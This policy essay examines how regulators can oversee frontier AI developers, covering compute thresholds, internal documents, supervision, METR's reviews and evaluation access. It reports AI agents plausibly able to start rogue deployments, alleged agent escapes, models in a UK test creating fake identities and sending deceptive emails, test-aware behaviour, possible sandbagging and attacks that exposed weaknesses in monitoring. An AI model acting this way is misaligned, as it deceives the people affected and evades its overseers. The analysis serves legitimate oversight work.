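The United States nearly made compute reports routine. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the largest models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), using its powers under the Defense Production Act.

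A company would have had to notify the bureau if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, either of two activities:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second and connections faster than 300 gigabits a second

Companies would email notices to the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover its training plans, who owned and held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

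The imaginary developer would not have had to report its current run or its cluster, whose peak speed is only a fifth of the limit. It would have had to report its next run, of 2 × 10^26 operations, before starting it. A cluster at the limit, working at 40% of its peak, could reach 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the duty to report clusters would have alerted the government to clusters that could train a covered model within a month.

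The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and estimated their total burden at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. Companies would presumably have spent most of that time on the detailed questions, since the initial notice was only an email.

The bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the rescission immediately halted the order's requirements for developers. The rule therefore produced no record of whether the reports were accurate or useful. The idea survives in a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would request proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud use.

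### Objections to compute thresholds

Critics mostly object to using compute to decide who must follow the rules, rather than to the reports themselves. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training-compute threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Several developments threaten one or both of these conditions.

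Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25, a seventh as much, to train GPT-5, which came out about six months later and was generally stronger. If both estimates are right, Grok-3 is above California's threshold but GPT-5 is below it, and OpenAI would be covered only if it had trained another model above the threshold.

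Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, reply that a threshold is a simple, imprecise way to pick out models for closer attention. A regulator can also adjust it, but the right direction depends on its purpose. A threshold that marks the point where models become dangerous should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced models should rise, since Epoch AI expects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long. There is also little agreement on the point where models become dangerous. Four proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

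Through **distillation**, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, the teacher, and keep much of the teacher's ability. Training a model with 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Counting the teacher's compute as well solves this problem when both models belong to the same company. If the imaginary model was the teacher, the total becomes 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. This doesn't work when the teacher is another developer's open-weight model, because *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would leave open resources out of the count.

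**Reinforcement learning** is the part of fine-tuning that rewards a model's successful answers. Caputo, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), argues that the era of ever-larger pre-training runs made AI development relatively easy for regulators to follow, because they could track chips and energy and roughly predict the results. A rule that counts only pre-training will miss a growing part of AI development. This is easy to correct in the legal definition. The 2024 US proposal defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

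The usual formula for training compute gives too low a figure for reinforcement learning because it omits the work of generating tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from one takes about six. If a model generates ten tokens for each one it learns from, the total is about 26 operations per weight for each token learned from, but the formula includes only six. An estimate based on the number of chips and the hours they ran covers both generation and learning, so it is the better check for reinforcement learning.

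**Compute spent in use.** A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or tries many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found that none bases duties on the compute used to run a model. It suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute when it answers. The hundredfold saving is illustrative and won't hold for every task, but compute spent in use can replace some training compute.

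If the threshold combined this compute with training compute, a popular model could pass it simply by answering many easy questions. Running the imaginary model takes 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so the compute spent running it would exceed its training compute after 90 trillion tokens. It makes more sense for regulators to ask how much compute the developer spends on a single task when it tests the model, and to require tests at the highest compute per task that customers or staff can use.

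**Split runs.** Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that a determined developer could train a model above current thresholds on many small, scattered clusters, at greater cost. His countermeasures include chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protections, and registration rules based on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that a developer could also divide a run between cloud providers, which would struggle to notice unless they shared information. A well-known company would have to hide such a project from its own staff, suppliers and accountants, so split runs are a more serious problem for a treaty than for domestic rules.

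### Thresholds based on spending

Some critics would regulate the company instead of the model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a fixed model threshold will eventually cover small firms that can't afford to comply. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large AI developers, whichever models they build.

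Legislation can identify developers by how much they spend. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training-cost threshold of $100 million, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. That threshold applied to the cost of a single model, not a developer's total spending. The proposed FRONTIER Act combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with higher tiers for developers that spend at least $1 billion or $10 billion on AI over 36 months, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

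A test based on a company's total AI spending would count experiments, reinforcement learning, distillation and failed runs, so the company would have less to gain from moving work between categories. Auditors also already know how to check accounts. But a company with many businesses has to decide which costs belong to AI. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with Google's chips, and its estimate of what Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Regulators would also see the accounts only after the money was spent, and the accounts wouldn't warn them of the next training run. A small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply would escape a spending test as easily as a compute test.

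Spending and compute limits work best together. Regulators can use spending to determine which companies have continuing duties, and compute to determine when those companies must report a particular training run. Regulators would still need a separate rule, based on test results, to cover dangerous models below both limits.

### What compute records can decide

Of the five decisions a regulator faces, compute records can settle only the first:

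| Decision | What the records contribute | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies the rules cover | The answer, if the rule uses compute | Whether a model below the threshold is dangerous |
| Whether a model may be released | Advance notice, so that testers can prepare | What the model can do and whether its safeguards work |
| Whether a developer keeps its commitments | A check on promises about computing power, such as a limit on the size of a run | Promises about testing, security or staff |
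| What happened in an incident | Which chips were running, when and for whom | What the model did and what the staff knew |
| How fast AI is advancing | Growth in computing power and how the company divides it | Gains from better algorithms |

For the last decision, a regulator should ask about a developer's other uses of compute as well as its large training runs. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew even faster, by 17-fold, because the chips also improved. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and the rest to serving users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that a threshold would catch. With quarterly totals for experiments, final training runs,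 internal use and customers, a regulator could see a shift towards automated research that a list of large runs would miss. Developers already need figures like these to plan their budgets.

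## Internal documents, risk reports and staff interviews

A regulator can learn from compute records that a company ran 20,000 chips for 52 days, but it has to read internal documents and talk to employees to learn what staff were worried about at the time.

Suppose engineers notice that a new model hides its mistakes, and a manager lets staff use it anyway because a competitor is about to launch. Testing the model might expose the flaw, but it wouldn't show who knew about it, who approved the model or why. An examiner also can't learn from the model's answers which employees can copy its weights, when staff started using it or what they allow it to do.

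Companies' use of models before release deserves particular attention because internal models often have fewer safeguards and more freedom. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes staff using helpful-only models, and internal systems that may read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Tests of the version customers get are a poor guide to such systems.

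Documents can also expose failures in the software around a model. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. The company also raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A test of the model alone would have missed the gap, because the filters are separate software.

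### Published reports, reports to regulators and raw records

Documents differ in who wrote them and for whom:

| | Examples | Who decides what goes in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Safety frameworks, descriptions of new models, public risk reports | The developer, which knows that competitors and investors will read them | They leave out secrets, and often the evidence |
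| Reports to the regulator | Quarterly risk summaries, the EU's Model Report | The developer, within the legal requirements | They are still the developer's own summary |
| Raw internal records | Test results, survey answers, minutes, emails, access lists | The staff who made them, usually for their own work | They are bulky and hard to interpret without help |

Interviews help with the last weakness, because the staff who produced a number can explain what it measures. They can also mention a document that the regulator didn't know to ask for.

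A good report makes the raw records easier to use. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic sets out eight claims about misalignment, the risk that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. A regulator could ask for the records behind each claim, which is much quicker than asking for everything.

### What the laws require

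California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Large developers have been able to register since 10 November. A week later, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

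Developers can choose to use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report when it puts one of the most capable models on the EU market. In the report, the developer describes the model and explains how it assessed and reduced the risks and why it judges them acceptable.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
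|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | In use, and the AI Office can enforce the Act behind it |
| What developers publish | A safety framework and reports on new models | The same | Summaries, where publishing them would help to reduce risk |
| What the regulator receives | Quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use | The same | The safety framework and a Model Report |
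| Main gap over internal use | No definition of "extensively", a word that triggers duties | The same | Detailed assessments only when a model goes to outsiders |

The two states also require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York exempts these reports from its public records law. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could share confidential safety reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

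Kwon and Casper examined the rules as they stood in January 2026 and found that California and New York would receive summaries of risk without the underlying test data, and would have no independent way to check them. Neither state's law defined which changes to a model a developer must disclose between reports. Only California protects certain employees who report problems. Only New York requires developers to register, so California has to work out for itself which companies its law covers.

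The European rules leave a different gap. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, but it counts a company's own use of a system as putting it into service. Kwon and Casper consider the boundary between research and internal use unclear. A model that writes code for its developer's next model could count as either. The code of practice narrows the gap by requiring signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, but it lets the company decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

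The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, a Senate bill, would let federal officials request code, training data and weights, which is far more than either state can obtain. However, the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that officials could not enforce it against a model that stays inside the company, and that they would first have to know which company to ask. The power to demand weights could therefore be useless for a model the regulator doesn't know about.

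### Supervision, as in banking

Under all these rules, the regulator reads an account written by the company. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise AI developers the way they already supervise banks. Even when they don't suspect an offence, bank supervisors can review internal documents, interview employees at any level, examine new products before launch and order changes when something worries them.

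For AI, Wills proposes a law that prohibits certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information about anything that concerned them and sit in on meetings. An official at a launch meeting might learn something that the reporting form doesn't cover, such as an engineer's objection to the launch, and could ask for the test that the engineer was worried about.

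The other half of the proposal is to give supervisors discretion. They might start with informal advice, go on to require changes or delay a launch, and in an extreme case revoke a licence. Wills thinks discretion suits a field where detailed rules soon go out of date and companies know more than the government. A company that is open with its supervisor can also expect lighter treatment, which gives it a reason to volunteer information.

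Wills acknowledges several risks. Officials with wide discretion could make arbitrary decisions or block useful products, and companies may not know what they have to do to comply. The scope of supervision could grow until the most serious risks get too little attention. Supervisors could also become too deferential, particularly if companies can offer them much higher salaries. This may be the hardest risk to avoid, because a supervisory agency needs people who understand frontier models, and developers want to hire the same people. Wills argues that government can attract them by offering a chance to serve the public and make important decisions.

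The supervisor's files would also attract hackers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had two security incidents in 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A government office holding every frontier developer's internal documents would be a more valuable target, although stolen documents, unlike stolen weights, would not let a thief run a model.

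### Four companies' internal models

Two of METR's investigations, in which companies took part voluntarily, give some idea of what a supervisor might learn. They also test the claim that a regulator without access to the weights cannot learn what it needs to know.

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how they used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), adds that the information covered the models' capabilities and alignment, and the measures for controlling them.

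METR organised its findings around means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would have the chance). It concluded that agents in use at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing. METR did not report that any agents had done so.

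To reach this conclusion, METR needed access to the models to judge the agents' abilities, and information from the companies about how closely staff were watching them. METR also read the models' chain of thought, as backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes, but a company can provide that on its own machines without handing over a copy of the weights.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose. The public therefore has METR's overall judgment but only part of the evidence for it. A supervisor with legal powers could read all the evidence, even if the published version stayed the same.

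A regulator that relies on monitoring to approve internal use should ask for the results of test attacks on the monitoring as well as a description of it, because a description doesn't prove that the monitoring works. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI.

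### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR's second investigation examined the pace of AI progress. Public releases are least informative for decisions about pace. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview staff. METR worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and spoke to about fifteen employees. It saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power and headcount, and staff surveys.

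Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. At that rate, a regulator with about three full-time investigators could repeat the exercise at five developers every year, though it would also need time from the companies' own staff.

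Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

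METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, a pace that doubled would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without the extra help from AI. The 80% estimate is the least certain of METR's figures, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

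The interviews showed how AI might be speeding up the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI assistance they tried many more ideas. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run, so the company as a whole speeds up much less.

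METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and remove non-public information from the published text. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.

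### What the internal data corrected

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written about the same subject in its August risk report. In the public version, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

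The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could not tell from it whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

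An earlier review by METR (2026) found a simpler error in a staff survey that Anthropic ran for its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had asked staff whether its Opus 4.6 model could automate research, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it.

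| What the developer had published | What fuller evidence showed | Would the weights have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey results in the February report | One of the "no" answers was missing | No |
| A research speed-up "not yet" of two, in August | A central estimate just below two, and possibly more | No |
| Progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, in an earlier description of a model | About 1.9 times, after adding newer internal models | Partly, by letting METR rerun the benchmarks |

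The last correction is the most useful for judging the pace. As Mowshowitz explains, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much weaker. METR got those scores from Anthropic's records and did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

With access to the models through an ordinary interface, METR could have checked the scores independently, without a copy of the weights. The weights would not have shown when staff started using each model, how much computing power went into research or why the work sped up. A regulator with the weights but no internal records would have known less about this question than METR did.

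METR reached conclusions that were less favorable to Anthropic than the company's public account, so the charge of blindness is too strong. But it is partly right, because METR worked from data that Anthropic chose to provide, and we can't tell from these cases whether an uncooperative company could have misled it.

The result also depends on how much the reviewers see. For another part of the August report, METR's reviewers received only Anthropic's internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. A reviewer who sees only the report can find gaps in its argument but can't discover that the author miscounted survey answers.

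### How documents fail

A company can mislead its regulator without writing anything false, by choosing which facts to include and how to describe them. Anthropic published a survey result suggesting that Mythos made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that Anthropic had not told readers what the question was or how long people spent answering it. A regulator should ask for the questionnaire and every answer, which might fit on a few pages.

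Public assurances also need to be checked against internal evidence. California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. If a court accepts this, the assurances were wrong, and the evidence against them was inside the company at the time.

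Redaction mainly harms readers who can't see the original. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic removed, but other readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. Keeping the details from competitors is reasonable, but it doesn't require withholding them from a regulator that can keep them confidential. Mowshowitz urges Congress to obtain the full report.

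Vague thresholds cause disagreement even among people who have seen the same evidence. For example, METR as an organisation thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the November assessment and Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. Estimates of the speed-up ran from 1.1 to 2.9, so if the threshold were two, a company could honestly argue either that it had crossed it or that it had not.

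Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that new laws increasingly rely on the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. A vague promise in a framework can become a vague legal duty. A usable threshold would specify the measure, the data and the method of analysis, and what the company must do when the margin of error includes the limit. It makes sense to count such a result as crossing a warning threshold, because a warning threshold is meant to prompt preparation before the danger is certain.

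A company may never have created some of the records a regulator wants. It has to fix a version and a date when it releases a product, but it can change an internal model continuously, so there may be no obvious point at which to do a new assessment. Staff don't write memos about warning signs they missed, and they may settle questions in conversation without keeping minutes. A power to demand documents does not help in these cases, so the rules also have to require companies to create certain records.

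One of the most useful facts in METR's assessment was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. With these dates, METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Developers could record that date for every model, along with the model's version, its tools and permissions, and who approved its use.

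## Evaluation results and testing through an interface

A regulator deciding on a release will probably rely more on the test results in a developer's files than on the memos and survey answers. A score can mislead even if staff recorded it honestly, because it depends on how they ran the test.

### From a reported score to a secret test

If a developer reports that its new model completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks, the score alone is weak evidence, because the regulator doesn't know which tools the model had, how many attempts it got or whether its safeguards were on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that some developers report results only with safeguards on. This makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

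The score is more informative if the developer also hands over its method and the transcripts. Suppose the transcripts show that the model refused 40 of the tasks and ran out of time on another 15. It then completed 12 of the 45 tasks it fully attempted, or 27%, more than twice the reported rate. If it could have done all the tasks it refused or didn't finish, it would have scored 67%. The regulator still has to trust that the developer handed over every transcript and didn't choose its best run.

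A regulator can remove some of the doubt about a reported score by repeating the test, changing the settings and seeing how much the result varies. The developer has to keep the same version of the model available for this, because a newer one may score differently. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, especially if they come from a public benchmark.

The strongest evidence comes from a test that the regulator wrote and kept secret, because the developer could not prepare the model for it. Such tests are expensive, and they become less reliable once the developer has seen the questions. When testers use the developer's interface, their questions pass through the developer's computers, so the testers need either new questions each time or an agreement that the developer will not keep the questions. Outsiders also can't check a secret test for mistakes, though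 a regulator can reduce this problem by publishing its method and a few sample questions.

### Why a clean result may be wrong

If a model completes a dangerous task, testers know that it can do so, unless it had memorised the answer or exploited a flaw in the test. If it fails, even on a secret test, they know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it was given.

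Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Much of it is improving the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work from step to step. A better scaffold can raise performance considerably without any change to the model, and the effect is largest on long tasks. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at each step of a four-step attack completes the whole attack 13% of the time. If a better scaffold raises its success rate at each step to 90%, the completion rate rises to 66%.

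Testers also need high rate limits (caps on how much they can use the model), because they may need many attempts to see a rare success. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 200 attempts on average. An attacker who can tell automatically whether an attempt worked can keep trying until one does. Testers who try ten times will see no success 95% of the time, and they need about 600 attempts to bring that down to 5%. If each attempt takes two hours and the developer's interface allows five at once, 600 attempts take ten days. If it allows 50 at once, they take one day.

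A model may refuse a task that it is able to do. The developer may have trained it to refuse, told it to refuse in the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's request), or added filters that block the request or the answer. Testers who remove only one of these safeguards may still see a refusal and mistake it for inability.

Outside evaluators also run out of time. Charnock and colleagues report that they had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one to three weeks, evaluators can use public benchmarks and basic prompting, but they usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that went wrong. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had given evaluators longer than that.

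Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Apollo, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. The problem has continued with newer models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents.

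The institute later replayed the scenario with other models and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of the test, or both.

A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. A regulator can partly check for this by asking how often the model mentioned being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 of 100 runs, and in 75 of the other runs it writes that it is probably in a test. The overall rate of misbehaviour is 5%, but the rate is 20% in the 25 runs where the model did not mention a test. The 20% figure may be closer to the rate in real use, though it could still be too low, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.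 A model might also deliberately underperform in a test of ability, which is hard to detect from its answers alone.

### Three dimensions and three levels of access

The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues propose more precise terms that separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, because a developer can be generous with one and strict with another. An evaluator with excellent access may learn less in three days than one with ordinary access would in a month.

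They divide the information into four kinds, each of which helps testers in a different way:

- **Training data:** a list of the dangerous topics that the developer included or removed suggests where to look for dangerous abilities.
- **Deployment settings:** the system prompt and the list of tools let testers work with the product as customers will use it.
- **Internal tests:** the developer's methods and results help testers find gaps and explain differences from their own scores.
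- **Safeguards:** details of the filters, and of how often they fail, help testers attack the weakest points.

They then combine the three dimensions into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box access before release, helpful-only and unfinished versions, chain of thought, filters that testers can switch off | Word probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses, fine-tuning on the testers' own data | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the testers define, direct access to the filters |
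| Information | Dangerous topics in the training data, system prompt and tools, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | Detailed test methods, settings for tools and for generating answers | Contents of the datasets, design of the scaffold, full internal reports and transcripts, thresholds of the filters |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No extra time | More than 20 business days |
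| Suggested use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A very large jump in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues describe the information at AL1 as minimal, but the level as a whole is fairly generous. Testers get several things that ordinary customers usually don't, including a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

The word probabilities at AL2 make some tests much more efficient. If a model gives a 2% probability to the dangerous answer in a multiple-choice question, testers who ask ten times have only an 18% chance of seeing that answer, while testers with the probabilities can read the 2% from a single reply. The advantage is smaller when the model reasons at length before answering, because its answer then depends on the reasoning it happened to follow.

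AL2 also includes ordinary fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues had classed as white-box access. A regulator that asks for "grey-box access" should therefore list the specific kinds of access it wants, since experts may understand the term differently.

Charnock and colleagues interpret the levels as corresponding to three standards in the code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement. Meeting one of the first two standards may not be enough to comply with the code. Charnock and colleagues based the levels on public information about the access developers grant, so evaluators may already have had more access in private.

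Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could offer AL2 now without significant security risks, because the model can stay on the developer's servers. But evaluators could use word probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and their notes on how to defeat its safeguards would help an attacker who obtained them. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire, logs of what evaluators do and confidentiality agreements, all of which take developer staff time.

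The main weakness of the proposal is that nobody has measured how much each level of access improves the results. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which deeper access exposed problems that black-box testing had missed, but they don't estimate what share of dangerous models testers would catch at AL1, AL2 or AL3. The regulator in the earlier worked example needed that figure to decide whether deeper access was worthwhile.

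It is also unclear how far one kind of access can replace another. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the three dimensions don't appear interchangeable, although they suggest that word probabilities or better information could partly make up for a short test. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that this varies between models.

### Four weeks without the weights

Testers can do a great deal at AL1 if the developer also allows heavy use of the model. For the imaginary hacking tests, four weeks might go like this:

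| Week | Work | What the testers need | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the developer's tests on the version it plans to release | The same version and settings | The reported score came from an unusual run |
| 2 | Repeat the tasks that the model refused | A helpful-only version, with the filters off | Refusals hid the model's ability |
| 3 | Study near misses, improve the scaffold and rerun those tasks hundreds of times | Chain of thought and high rate limits | The model failed because of poor tools or too few attempts |
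| 4 | Run secret tasks, then switch the safeguards back on and attack them | A promise that the developer won't keep the questions | The model had memorised answers, or its safeguards fail |

The chain of thought is especially useful in the third week because it helps testers distinguish between failures that might look the same in the outputs. If a model writes a correct plan for an attack and then fails because a program is missing, the testers can install the program and try again. If its plan makes no sense, better tools are unlikely to help.

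The British test in July shows how much testers can learn by watching what a model does. They could see the fake accounts and deceptive emails without examining activations, but they might have missed the problem if they had only questioned the model. According to the institute's October report, Mythos 5 often said such an attack would be harmful when testers asked it separately, but telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate.

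The July test also shows that this kind of testing can be dangerous, so a regulator that asks for a model without safeguards has to supply its own. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important cyber filters. Nolan reports that the institute is now building network controls and monitoring that can catch such behaviour as it happens.

Testing through an interface is unreliable for finding hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, and at AL1 testers can't see what the model could do after fine-tuning. The lack of fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can alter, and for closed models that a thief might steal. It matters less when the regulator wants to know what customers could do with a closed model that they can't fine-tune, because the customers will use an interface too. Some developers let customers fine-tune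 their models, and testers should then be able to fine-tune them too.

### Testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the US government under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with other developers. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI therefore already gets one of the most useful parts of AL1.

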